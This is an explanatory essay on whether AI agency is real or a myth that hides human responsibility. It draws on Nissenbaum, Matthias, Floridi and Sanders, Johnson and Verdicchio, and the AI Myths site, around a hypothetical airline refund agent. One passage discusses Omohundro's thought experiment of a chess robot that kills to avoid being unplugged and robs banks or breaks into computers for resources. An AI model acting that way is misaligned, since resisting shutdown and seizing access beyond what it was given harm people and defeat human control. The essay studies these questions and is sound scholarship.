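# Is AI agency a myth that hides human agency? The argument and its rebuttal

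## What agency, autonomy and accountability mean in this dispute

The dispute over AI agency is about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in any real sense, or whether describing them as acting hides the people who build, train, sell and use them. Agency, in its broadest sense, is the capacity to act or bring about outcomes. Critics have long objected that phrases like "the computer refused" leave out the people who made the refusal happen, which makes it harder to hold them to account. Others, many of them AI risk researchers, share the worry about accountability but think the agency is real and growing. The argument became more pressing once companies began to sell "AI agents", systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

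The two sides mean different things by "agency", "autonomy" and "accountability", and distinguishing these meanings resolves some of the disagreement.

### The refund case

After a week of storms, an airline has 10,000 refund claims, and its managers give an AI agent the goal of clearing them. The agent approves 6,000 and rejects 4,000, but the airline owed refunds on 1,200 of the rejected claims. The refund policy requires "supporting documents", and it later emerges that the agent rejected every claim that arrived without a boarding pass. Many passengers never had one, because the airline cancelled their flights before check-in opened.

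People decided a good deal of this:

- The developer, the company that trained the underlying model, chose what kind of output to reward in training and told the airline that the product needed little supervision.
- Data labellers, working for a contractor, rated sample answers during training. Their instructions favoured firm verdicts over requests for more information.
- The airline's managers set the goal, gave the system access to the bookings and the payment system, skipped a trial run, and put one employee in charge of checking rejections.
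- That employee confirmed 800 rejections a day for five days. In an eight-hour day this leaves 36 seconds for each.

But nobody wrote the boarding-pass rule. It emerged while the system was running, as did the order in which the system handled the claims, the records it looked up for each one, and the wording of the letters. The dispute is partly about whether the system "decided" these things.

The mechanism is simpler than the word "agent" suggests. A language model on its own produces text in response to text. Engineers turn it into an agent by placing it inside a program called the harness. The harness gives the model a goal and standing instructions, and connects it to tools, such as a search of the bookings database or a command that pays out money. When the model's output includes a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives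 next. This cycle repeats until the task is complete or the harness stops it. The software developer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, summarises this as "tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes an example close to the refund case. An agent filing travel expenses runs into a spending cap that it has no information about, and may pause to ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy. The refund agent could have paused in the same way over "supporting documents". An investigation would have to find out whether its failure to do so came from the training, the harness or the managers' instructions.

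### Four senses of agency

In May 2026 the research consortium IVADO held a symposium on whether philosophers and AI researchers mean the same thing by "agency". They often do not, judging from Facal's (2026) conference report in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. The AI safety researcher Tegan Maharaj attributed many of the disagreements to bad translation between the two vocabularies. Four senses of "agency" matter in this dispute.

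Goal-directed agency is the least demanding kind. A system has it to the extent that its behaviour tends towards some outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, divide agency into seven capacities, including representing the environment, planning and learning from feedback, and a system can have more or less of each. By their account, a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has a little agency, while a speck of dust that drifts along the same path has none. The refund agent would have much more agency than the vacuum cleaner. People gave it its end goal, but the sub-goals and means were its own, which is how Chai and Railton describe most current AI agents.

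Some philosophers will not grant even this much. Xabier Barandiaran holds that an agent must keep itself in existence through its own activity, as a bacterium does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, artificial systems lack even "minimal agency" by that test. At the symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo used the same phrase to mean goal-directed, adaptive behaviour, with no mention of metabolism. So two people could disagree about whether the refund agent has "minimal agency" while agreeing on everything it does.

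Intentional agency is closer to what philosophers have usually meant by the word. It requires beliefs, desires and intentions that cause the behaviour and make sense of it from the agent's own point of view. In the encyclopedia's example, a person turns on a light, which alerts a burglar. She meant only to turn on the light, but alerting the burglar is still something she did, because both descriptions fit the same event and she intended it under one of them. Likewise, the airline's reviewer meant to confirm a rejection, not to refuse a valid claim, but the refusal is still her act. On this view, the software acted only if it intended what it did under some description. If it had no such intention, it malfunctioned, as a lock does when it jams, and did not make a mistake.

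How to settle that is contested. On Daniel Dennett's approach, we can attribute beliefs to a system wherever doing so helps us predict its behaviour well, and saying "it believes that a claim needs a boarding pass" lets us predict the next rejection very well. Realists about the mind require the right internal states behind the behaviour. At the symposium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that they reproduce statistical patterns in text.

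Moral agency is the capacity to act on reasons of right and wrong, and so to be a fit target of blame. The rebuttal's defenders mostly don't mean this when they speak of AI agency. One exception is Patricia Gautrin, who works on artificial moral agents. She suggested at the symposium that a system might acquire a morally relevant kind of agency through its social role, without consciousness. Some writers define moral agents by how a society treats them. For the computer scientist Bryson (2019), responsibility is a property that a society assigns to individuals, and moral agents are whoever bears it. A family may hold a dog responsible for where it pees, while a government will hold only legal persons responsible. If moral agency is a capacity, people have to discover whether the refund agent has it, whereas on Bryson's definition the question is closer to a policy choice.

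Attributed agency is the agency that people ascribe to something, rightly or wrongly. An airline that writes "our AI system has decided to reject your claim" attributes agency to its software. People do this readily, and often explain even the movements of animated objects by beliefs and desires. The attribution is a fact about the speaker and the audience, so something can have attributed agency without having any of the other kinds.

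### Autonomy

"Autonomous" is also ambiguous. An autonomous machine operates without human intervention while running, whereas an autonomous person is self-governing, or acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically their own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) puts it. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace the human sense to Immanuel Kant, for whom an autonomous being gives itself the moral law. They argue that confusing the two senses does practical harm, because people then accept "autonomous behaviour" as an explanation of a failure and don't ask who set the permissions. The refund agent could work through the night with no one watching, which makes it autonomous in the machine sense but doesn't tell us whether it governs itself.

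Machine autonomy is also different from agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, deny them agency because their actions affect only the product they are making. Requiring a human click before each rejection makes the refund agent less autonomous, but it still applies the boarding-pass rule, which nobody instructed it to use. The person clicking is fully autonomous in Kant's sense of self-government, but with 36 seconds per claim she may have little control over the outcomes.

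### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Moral responsibility means being rightly open to praise or blame for an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, most accounts require that the person had some causal influence on the outcome, could have considered the consequences, and was free to choose.

The people in the refund case meet these conditions to very different degrees. The labellers contributed something but could hardly have foreseen a dispute about boarding passes. The reviewer might have noticed that cancelled flights often produce no boarding passes, but she had little freedom to act on this. The managers seem more responsible, because although they did not foresee that particular rule, a trial on a hundred claims would probably have exposed it, and nothing prevented them from running one. The developer is harder to judge, since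 much depends on what it knew about the model's tendencies and what it told the airline. When several people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to work out who is responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

Accountability means having to explain an outcome to someone, such as the passengers or a regulator, and to bear the consequences. The accountable person need not be at fault. The airline's chief executive, for example, may have to answer publicly for a system she had never heard of.

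Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm, and it can exist without blame. The airline in this example owes 1,200 passengers their fares even if no one there behaved badly. A manager might deserve a good deal of blame but owe nothing personally.

Writers often blur these terms. *What is accountability?*, part of the online course Ethics of AI, defines accountability as being "responsible or answerable", which merges two of the ideas, although it separates moral from legal responsibility. People also often conflate responsibility with liability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing points out, and then overlook answerability. Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs, in a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, would split the catch-all word "responsibility" into accountability, liability, and praise and blame. These distinctions matter for the dispute because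 the complaint that agency talk "weakens accountability" could mean that passengers blame the wrong party, that nobody has to explain, or that nobody pays, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Three questions that run together

With the vocabulary sorted out, the dispute turns out to contain three questions:

- Does the system have agency, and in which sense?
- What does saying so do to listeners?
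- Who is responsible?

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, though people often argue as if it did. If an airline tells a passenger "our AI agent rejected your claim", the sentence is true in the goal-directed sense of "agent", but it may still leave her thinking that there is no person worth complaining to. If an experiment showed that such letters lead readers to blame the airline less, that would be a good reason to reword them, but it would not be evidence about what the software is.

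Some worries about AI's effects do not depend on whether the software is an agent. At the symposium, the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel set that question aside and asked how convincing imitations of agency affect social life. He was concerned about "agentic distrust", in which people who cannot tell humans from machines may start to treat real humans as objects to manage or ignore.

Whether the system is an agent also doesn't settle who is responsible. Suppose Hattiangadi is wrong and the refund agent has beliefs and intentions in the full sense. The airline's human clerks have them too, yet the airline still has to put things right when a clerk wrongly refuses a refund, and managers who trained the clerk badly still deserve blame. Now suppose the software is a mere tool. Then the software can't be blamed, but the developer, the labellers, the managers and the reviewer could all still be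 responsible, and we can't tell which of them is just from knowing that a human did it. The passengers' beliefs don't settle the question either. Even if all 1,200 blamed the computer, the managers would be no less responsible for skipping the trial run.

The questions are related, however. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, that the less people can control a complex computer system, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. He called the result a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly take the blame. If he is right, a fact about the system affects whether anyone is responsible. But his argument also depends on a premise about how much control responsibility requires, which can be challenged. For example, the owner of a dangerous dog is often to blame for a bite even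 though they can't predict whom it will bite. Critics of agency talk also need a further premise to get from "this language misleads people" to "there is no agency here".

### The two positions

Critics hold that AI is a tool that people use and that its agency is a myth. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI Myths* puts the view in nearly those words. On this view, talk of AI agency masks human decisions and labour and helps to obscure who is accountable. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also describes how the idea of AI is used to obscure accountability.

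In their rebuttal, Chan and colleagues (Maharaj among them) accept that danger but argue that AI agency in the goal-directed sense is real, comes in degrees and is growing. They think humans stay responsible throughout, and that people who dismiss AI agency as impossible will fail to recognise when they are giving up their own agency.

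## From blaming the computer to "sociotechnical blindness", 1996 to 2017

People were using computers to avoid blame long before anyone sold AI agents. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, a 1996 essay about ordinary, hand-written software, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that as institutions handed important work to computers, it was getting harder to find anyone who would answer for the resulting harm. Her leading example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with faulty control software that killed and injured patients in the 1980s.

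### Four barriers to accountability

Nissenbaum asked why moral blame becomes hard to place once a computer is part of the story, and she described four barriers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), with Nissenbaum as a co-author, later revisited them for machine learning. The refund case could easily run into all four:

- Many hands: the developer, the labellers, the managers and the reviewer each did a part, which makes it hard to divide the blame.
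- Bugs: developers can shrug off errors as unavoidable. The airline's supplier might say that any system handling 10,000 claims will get some wrong.
- The computer as scapegoat: people shift blame to the machine as if it were a moral agent. A call-centre worker tells the passenger that "the system" rejected her claim.
- Ownership without liability: companies keep their property rights in software but avoid the duty to pay for the harm it does. The developer charges the airline for every claim, and its contract excludes any payment for wrong decisions.

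The critical position descends from the scapegoat barrier. Nissenbaum's point doesn't depend on machines lacking thoughts, beliefs or desires, though *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (2023) explains the barrier that way. Scapegoats are usually people. A manager who shifts the blame onto a junior clerk does something wrong even though the clerk has beliefs and desires, and it is scapegoating because the manager escapes the blame.

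Cooper's doctoral thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), attributes the barriers to the way companies produce software and institutions adopt it, the mystique around computers, and the political economy in which the industry has thrived, rather than to the nature of software. If so, people could lower them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nissenbaum was mainly interested in answerability rather than in who has to pay compensation. She assumed throughout that some people ought to answer and that the difficulty was in reaching them.

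### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, thought that in some cases no person can be held responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) ties responsibility to control, which he takes to mean knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

With ordinary machines, he argues, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. It describes what the machine will do, so whoever switches it on accepts the consequences. If someone's candle burns the house down, that is their own fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. Sometimes nobody is at fault, as when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Society absorbs the loss through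 taxes or insurance, as it does with other accidents.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns by storing images of the ground it has crossed, recording how difficult each stretch was, and using these records to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, no command from the operator caused the fall. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered on Mars.

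Matthias's best-known example is based on AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. AIBO could learn new movements, and Matthias imagines an advanced version that adjusts its walk to improve its performance. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. Matthias asks whether we should blame the manufacturer, the parents who switched it on, or nobody.

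Matthias supports these stories with an account of how programming has changed. A traditional programmer writes every statement and can find and correct any mistake. In an expert system, which reasons from stored rules, the programmer no longer fixes the order of the steps but can still read the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights instead of readable rules, so its makers can find out what it has learned only by testing it. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, can continue after the product is sold. A lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower has to try out strategies to find out which work, so its makers must permit some errors. In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution produces the program itself. Matthias describes the programmer's role as changing from "coder" to "creator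 of software organisms".

He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a widening responsibility gap.

Matthias's argument depends largely on what exactly a person has to control to be responsible. In his lift example, an important executive waits half an hour on the 34th floor and misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait. But Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, then sets this aside as "a different point", though it looks like the main one. In another footnote, he dismisses statistical predictions, such as that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, because they don't guarantee against errors. But we don't usually ask for guarantees. A drug company cannot tell which patient will suffer a rare side effect, and we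 still expect it to answer for how often this happens and for whether it warned people.

Matthias's own medical example also shows this kind of control. He discusses a system that looks for lung cancer in images of cells. Its designers made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a tumour. They could not foresee any particular misdiagnosis, but they chose which type of error would be more common. There is a responsibility gap here only if responsibility requires control over the individual outcome, and Matthias doesn't argue that it does.

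### Can software be accountable but not responsible?

In the same year, Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders proposed a different response to the difficulty of finding a responsible human, which was to count some software as a moral agent. On the classical view, as Brey (2014) describes it, moral agency brings both responsibility and accountability with it. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders pull these apart. For them, something is an agent if it is

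- interactive, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state,
- autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without a stimulus, and
- adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Floridi and Sanders argue that an artificial agent is a moral agent if it can do good or evil, even if it has no free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality".

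Whether something passes these tests depends on what they call the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. One of their examples is a noughts and crosses machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes. Each of about 300 board positions has its own box, which contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. An operator picks a bead at random, plays that move, and after the game removes beads for losing moves or adds beads for good ones. After enough games, the machine stops losing. An observer who watches only the games sees a player whose strategy improves, and at that level the machine is an agent. It is not an agent at the level of an observer who also sees the boxes and the rulebook, because that observer sees a fixed procedure for moving beads around.

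Floridi and Sanders conclude that artificial agents can be accountable without being responsible. But by "accountable" they mean only that the agent is the source of a good or bad outcome, not that it has to explain the outcome and bear the consequences. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of a good outcome, though nobody thinks the dog is responsible. In the refund case, they would say that the wrongful rejections came from the software and that someone should modify, disconnect or delete it, which few people would dispute.

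Their reasons are more contentious. Teams write software using components whose origin they may not know, and other people maintain it for years, so Floridi and Sanders doubt that we can always find an accountable human. This is the problem of many hands that Nissenbaum described, but she took it as a reason to look harder for the people responsible. Identifying the software as the source does not prevent anyone from looking for them, but an organisation that wants to avoid being held responsible could easily treat it as the end of the inquiry.

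Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology at the University of Virginia, disagreed with both sides of this debate. In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) argues that computers are neither moral agents nor morally neutral. She takes five conditions for action from the philosophical literature: the agent has an internal state that includes beliefs, desires and an "intending to act", the agent behaves outwardly, the internal state causes the behaviour, the behaviour has an effect, and the effect falls on someone who can be harmed or helped. Computers can meet all but the first, because they lack the intending to act, which Johnson traces to human freedom. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun at hand, but only John forms the intention and shoots.

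She does allow that computers have "intentionality", meaning that their designers have set them up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. A landmine has intentionality in this sense too. If a child steps on one years after a war, neither its designers nor the soldiers who buried it intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. Johnson then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm, and learns which methods work best. Its designer and user may no longer know how it does this. In her view they are just as involved as before, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn", but they have taken a risk with consequences they can't foresee.

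The part about freedom is the weaker half of Johnson's case. She says we have no way of knowing whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the relevant way, but she concludes that computers can never be independent moral agents. Her premise supports only the conclusion that we don't know whether they can be. Many philosophers also think freedom is compatible with determinism, and they would reject her test. The landmine argument doesn't depend on any of this, because the soldiers are responsible for burying the mine whether or not we count the mine as a moral agent.

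### Reframing AI discourse

A decade later, in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Johnson and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo developed these ideas into a proposal for how people should talk about AI. They were responding to public warnings about uncontrollable machines and worried, among other things, that misplaced fear would impede AI research. Their argument has five steps.

They first distinguish the computational artefact from the AI system. An artefact may be a program alone, a program with sensors (as in a thermostat), or a program with sensors and moving parts (as in a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner). An AI system is the artefact together with the people who launch it, monitor it and use its output, and the institutions that give the output a meaning. A military drone may select its own target, for example, but people decide whether to launch it, and its strike is an act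 of war only because governments treat it as one. Johnson and Verdicchio's companion paper, *AI Anxiety*, compares a trading program with a stock exchange. It would make no sense for a market's bots to keep trading after the investors and companies had gone.

An artefact is autonomous to the extent that its course of action is settled at run time, without human intervention, and in response to its environment. Imagine a program that buys shares in the best available company, using criteria that its designers have written into the code. When two companies tie, the program could ask its user to choose, or it could break the tie alone, by alphabetical order, by the companies' ages or with a random number. The program that breaks ties alone seems more autonomous. Yet the absence of human intervention doesn't seem to be enough for autonomy, because a program that prints the first hundred prime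 numbers would then be autonomous too. Its programmer settles in advance everything it will do, whereas the trading program's purchases depend on market data that arrive while it is running.

Under this definition, autonomy comes in degrees, and sensors and moving parts add to it. A sprinkler that measures soil moisture is more autonomous than one on a timer, and a robot that roams the neighbourhood watering gardens is more autonomous still. The definition is also fairly easy to meet. A trading program that breaks ties alphabetically meets it, although a person wrote the rule that settles every tie.

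Johnson and Verdicchio then explain that autonomous artefacts are unpredictable mainly because people stop watching them. The owner of the garden robot doesn't know where it is, and the trader can't predict the next purchase without knowing the state of the market. Random numbers also make artefacts harder to predict. Most programs compute them from something like the exact time on the computer's clock, which hardly anyone knows to the millisecond. Some devices use the path of a photon, which nobody can predict even in principle.

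But this unpredictability has limits. Designers choose the sensors, which determine what can influence the machine. Its moving parts and programmed operations restrict what it can do. We can't predict a Roomba's path across the floor, but we know it won't fly or climb the walls. If its code contains no operation for computing the square root of 2, it won't compute that either. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that learning doesn't remove these limits. A future Roomba might learn from its owner's complaints not to suck up Lego, but its behaviour would stay within the limits of its program and hardware.

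The fourth step of the argument is that people who don't know how computers work understand "autonomous" in the human sense, and infer that programming can't be enough to contain such a machine.

Finally, Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking the people and decisions that make AI systems what they are. This blindness makes the technology seem to develop by itself. But to get from today's AI to any future AI, people will have to decide what research to fund, what to build, what to connect it to and where to use it. Johnson and Verdicchio's advice is to "follow the humans".

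### The robot dog and the chess robot

They can therefore answer Matthias that the designers who gave the robot dog the ability to gallop and the goal of saving battery power should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. They say Matthias could call the injury unforeseeable only because he had hidden this omission.

This is a convincing answer about the dog. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the galloping, but anyone can predict that a heavy toy moving around a home will sometimes encounter a child. The answer is less convincing for the refund agent. A robot can detect an obstacle with a sensor, so a designer can build in "avoid obstacles". A designer can't build in "don't reject valid claims" in the same way, because working out which claims are valid was the agent's whole task. The airline could have tested for mistakes, but it had no simple rule to add that would have prevented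 them.

Johnson and Verdicchio's other main target is the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had imagined a robot whose only goal was to play good chess. In his scenario, the robot would kill a person who tried to unplug it, because its goal gives it no reason not to. It would also seek money and computing power, so it might rob banks and break into computers.

They reply that Omohundro has mistaken a metaphor for a fact. Self-protection is a natural trait of living things, and a robot would have it only if people's instructions produced it. *AI Anxiety* also asks "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" To stab someone, a chess robot would need an arm that could handle a knife, sensors that could locate the victim, and software to connect them. People would have to build all this, or at least give the robot the means to acquire it, and releasing such a robot would be irresponsible.

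Johnson and Verdicchio's complaint about metaphor misses Omohundro's reasoning, at least in the passages they quote. He does talk of a "drive", but his argument doesn't need anything like an animal instinct. If a system chooses actions by how much they help it play chess, and it can work out that an unplugged robot plays no chess, it will favour actions that keep it plugged in unless something else in its goal counts against them. Its designers don't have to add self-protection. The argument does require a machine that can plan very well, and Johnson and Verdicchio were right that the machines of 2017 were nothing like that.

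The question about the knife is decisive for a robot that can only move chess pieces, but it is less helpful with the break-ins. A program needs little more than a network connection to attack another computer, and its designers might supply one for an innocent reason, such as downloading old games.

### Does limiting a machine mean controlling it?

Both replies depend on the premise that artefacts' behaviour is "in the control of the humans that design them". In 2017, Johnson and Verdicchio supported this premise by pointing out that the program and the hardware limit the range of possible outputs. Chan and colleagues later rejected it.

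Limits on a machine's behavior do amount to control when all the behavior they allow is acceptable. The Roomba is an easy example because no path it can take across the carpet is much worse than another, so its designers don't need to know which one it will take.

The refund agent is different. Even if its designers had limited it as tightly as possible, so that it could only approve or reject each claim, it would still have had 2^10,000 ways to deal with 10,000 claims. Those limits would have allowed both the pattern that gets every claim right and one that rejects every passenger whom the airline owes money. The harm in the refund case happened entirely within the limits, and the designers could have narrowed them further only by making the decisions themselves.

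Johnson and Verdicchio give an example of this themselves. In 2016 Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot that learned from other users and was soon posting racial slurs. They correctly point out that only the content of its tweets was unpredictable, and that it didn't, for instance, learn to use internet banking, but the content of the tweets was the problem.

Hardware also limits a system much less when the equipment is general-purpose. A robot arm can reach only so far, and its purpose is often obvious. A program that can run commands on a computer with internet access can do much of what a person can do at a keyboard, and several incidents with AI agents in 2026 involved this kind of access. It is still true that such a program "can only use the tools we gave it", but knowing this helps very little in predicting what will happen.

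*AI Anxiety* is more cautious than *Reframing AI Discourse* on this point. Johnson and Verdicchio mention that AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, made moves that surprised its creators. They also warn that people may adopt "inadequately bounded AI", which can get out of human control, and that this problem already exists for certain systems. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that designers control what artefacts do, unless "control" means that they could have controlled it if they had been more careful.

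### Is a learned behaviour an instruction?

Johnson and Verdicchio also defend the premise by arguing that a robot can pull a trigger only if the relevant instruction is in its memory, where a programmer put it "either directly" or "indirectly by means of machine learning". To deny this, they argue, is to believe that machines can produce acts out of nothing, as if by magic.

The no-magic argument uses "instruction" in two senses. To an engineer, an instruction is whatever inside the machine makes the motor turn. Every robot movement has one, just as every movement of a human arm has a nerve signal behind it. In everyday speech, an instruction is something a person tells someone or something to do. The argument shows that there must always be an instruction in the engineer's sense, but it would have to show that there is one in the everyday sense to prove that a human is in control.

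The matchbox machine shows the difference between programming how a machine learns and choosing what it learns. Its builder wrote the rule for adding and removing beads, and decided that winning was good. He didn't have to write "take the centre square", or even know whether that was a good move. After a few hundred games, the beads in the relevant box may heavily favour that move, because of both the rule and the games the machine happened to play. Against a different opponent, the same rule could have left different beads. So Johnson's phrase "learns as it was programmed to learn" is correct about the rule for learning, but leaves open who chose what the machine learned.

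In this case, someone could at least open the boxes and count. Matthias argued that nobody can inspect a neural network this way to see what it has learned, and that people successfully use such networks for tasks whose rules they could not have written themselves. *Reframing AI Discourse* gives a good example of learning by trial. Google's engineers trained robotic arms to open a door by giving them roughly suitable movements, adding small random changes and keeping whatever worked best. The engineers told the arms to open the door, but it would be odd to say they told them to use the exact movement that emerged, since the experiment was meant to find it.

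Johnson and Verdicchio come close to saying this at the start of their paper, where they define AI research as designing artefacts that can achieve a goal without a programmer fully specifying their course of action. By that definition, designers often leave part of the course of action open on purpose.

Learned behaviour can still be related to what people asked for. "Clear the refund claims" is an instruction in the everyday sense, and the boarding-pass rule was a bad way of carrying it out. A manager who gives a human clerk the same instruction hasn't told the clerk to demand boarding passes either, but that doesn't settle whether the manager did anything wrong.

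### Responsibility without detailed control

Johnson and Verdicchio used the control premise to show that humans are responsible for what artefacts do and that the fear of uncontrollable AI is misdirected. The first conclusion holds without the premise. Near the end of *Reframing AI Discourse* they write that putting a robot capable of harming people into the world "is a human act", and that the people who release it will be responsible for the consequences. That claim depends only on people deciding whether to build a machine, what to connect it to, how much to test it and whether to keep it running. It also fits Johnson's earlier remark that the designers and users of learning programs take risks.

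The second conclusion is harder to defend. If someone fears that a machine will do what nobody wanted, it is little comfort to hear that its makers chose to release it. The makers may be choosing badly, as Johnson and Verdicchio themselves warn, and the fact that they chose would not make the machine less dangerous.

Later replies to Matthias have mostly relied on the idea that people can be responsible without controlling the details. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 response to Floridi and Sanders, examines whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. It argues that the designer is fully responsible if the agent can't modify the table of rules that governs its behaviour, and keeps a strong share of the responsibility even if the agent can rewrite the whole table.

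An essay published by the Frankfurt School, a German business school, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing the choice of goals from the choice of means. If Smith hires Jones to service a car and Jones doesn't do it, Jones is responsible when a fault goes unnoticed. But a machine that chooses only the means to a goal someone else has set can't take responsibility away from that person. The essay compares the machine to a dog that Jackson orders to destroy the neighbour's furniture. Jackson is responsible, even though the dog does all the damage.

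The comparison doesn't quite fit, because Jackson wants the furniture destroyed, while the managers in the refund case didn't want to reject valid claims. A closer comparison would be an owner who sends a dog to fetch the newspaper on a street full of children, and the dog knocks one of them over. The owner may well be to blame, but for carelessness, and we would want to know how the dog had behaved before and whether a lead would have helped.

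Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to include new kinds of technology. Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, asks those who believe in the gap to explain when it occurs and why we should worry if it does.

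Königs's questions are difficult for Matthias. If the makers of the robot dog took an unreasonable risk, they are to blame, and there is no gap. If they tested it thoroughly, warned the buyers and took only a reasonable risk, then perhaps nobody is to blame. But nobody is to blame when the technician loses the vehicle in the sandstorm either, and Matthias didn't think that case threatened morality. We could treat the harm the learning machine caused as another accident and make sure someone compensates the child.

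The comparison with ordinary accidents is harder to accept when the harms are frequent and the same companies profit from them each time. A harder case is one in which the overall risk is unreasonable but each contribution to it looks reasonable. A developer might test its model on ordinary claims and find few errors. An airline might rely on those tests, and a reviewer might rely on the airline, with none of them knowing that the others had not considered cancelled flights. It may be hard to call any one of them reckless. But this problem is about how people divide work and share information, and Nissenbaum had described it, as the problem of "many hands", for software that couldn't learn.

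## The AI Myths project and the people behind AI systems

In 2020 Johnson and Verdicchio's argument reached a wider public through AI Myths, a website on eight common misconceptions about AI, including "AI has agency". Its creator, Daniel Leufer, has a doctorate in philosophy from KU Leuven in Belgium. He built the site during a fellowship that Mozilla ran with the Ford Foundation, while the digital rights organisation Access Now hosted him.

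The list began at RightsCon 2019, a conference in Tunis, where people from civil society, academia, government and industry brainstormed the "most insidious" misconceptions, according to AI Myths' *The project*. Others then ranked them in a survey, and Leufer settled on eight after more consultation. These people were picking the most harmful myths, which aren't necessarily the ones furthest from the truth. Leufer grants on AI Myths that "in no case is there a simple, straightforward refutation" of the eight.

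### A claim about AI and three claims about its audience

The Mozilla Foundation's summary of the agency myth contains four claims:

- AI is a tool that people use to do things.
- Talk of AI agency overstates what AI can do.
- Such talk diffuses accountability when AI does harm.
- It masks the human labour that the industry runs on.

The claim that AI is a tool is about AI itself, while the other claims are about how talk of AI agency affects the people who hear it. Those other claims could all be true even if some AI systems were agents.

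Leufer's main example on AI Myths is a magazine headline, "AI can now design cities, but should we let it?" The story was about researchers who used machine learning to work out from survey answers which street scenes people find beautiful, and then to edit pictures of ugly streets to match. Leufer thinks that readers of the headline may be curious to let "AI" try, since human planners have made many mistakes, but that they will be warier if they hear instead that some people claim to have a good computer program for designing cities. They may then ask who rated the streets. If the raters were mostly young, white and middle-class, the program could promote gentrification.

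This is a good argument for the claims about effects, and it doesn't rely on the tool claim. If the researchers had trained a team of human planners on the same survey, we would still want to know who answered it.

To support the claim that AI is a tool, Leufer argues that no AI system pulls its outputs "out of thin air", because people design and calibrate it, so its outputs result from many human decisions. That is true, but a refund clerk's decisions also depend on whoever hired her, trained her and wrote the refund policy, and nobody concludes that she is a tool. Leufer's examples mostly target the idea that AI acts "according to its own desires", which is intentional agency. He doesn't argue against goal-directed agency, which doesn't require desires.

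Rachel Jang, then a student in Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, wrote a part of the site that illustrates the worry about accountability. She discusses DABUS, a computer system whose creator, Stephen Thaler, named it instead of himself as the inventor of a drinks container and a signalling light. The European and British patent offices refused the applications. If the law treated such a system as a person and one of its inventions hurt someone, its makers could use that status to avoid paying damages. Jang suggests that existing law may be enough, including vicarious liability, under which one party is legally responsible for what another does. Courts usually apply that doctrine to employers whose employees cause harm, and employees are certainly agents, so her remedy doesn't depend on AI being a tool.

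### Rewriting the headlines

The site also has a widget that shows a bad headline and replaces it with a more accurate, slightly cheeky one when the reader presses "debunk". It turns "Would AI be better at governing than politicians??" into a question about whether "unelected people who hide behind a smokescreen of technology" would govern better than elected people.

The original headline contrasts "AI" with "politicians" as if nobody owned the AI. The new one makes an important addition by including the people who would own a governing AI system, choose its training data, and write its instructions and be able to change them. But it also accuses these people of hiding, and it leaves the software out of the comparison. If the owners couldn't predict how their system would set taxes, that would be one of the best reasons not to let it govern, and a reader of the new headline could easily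 miss it.

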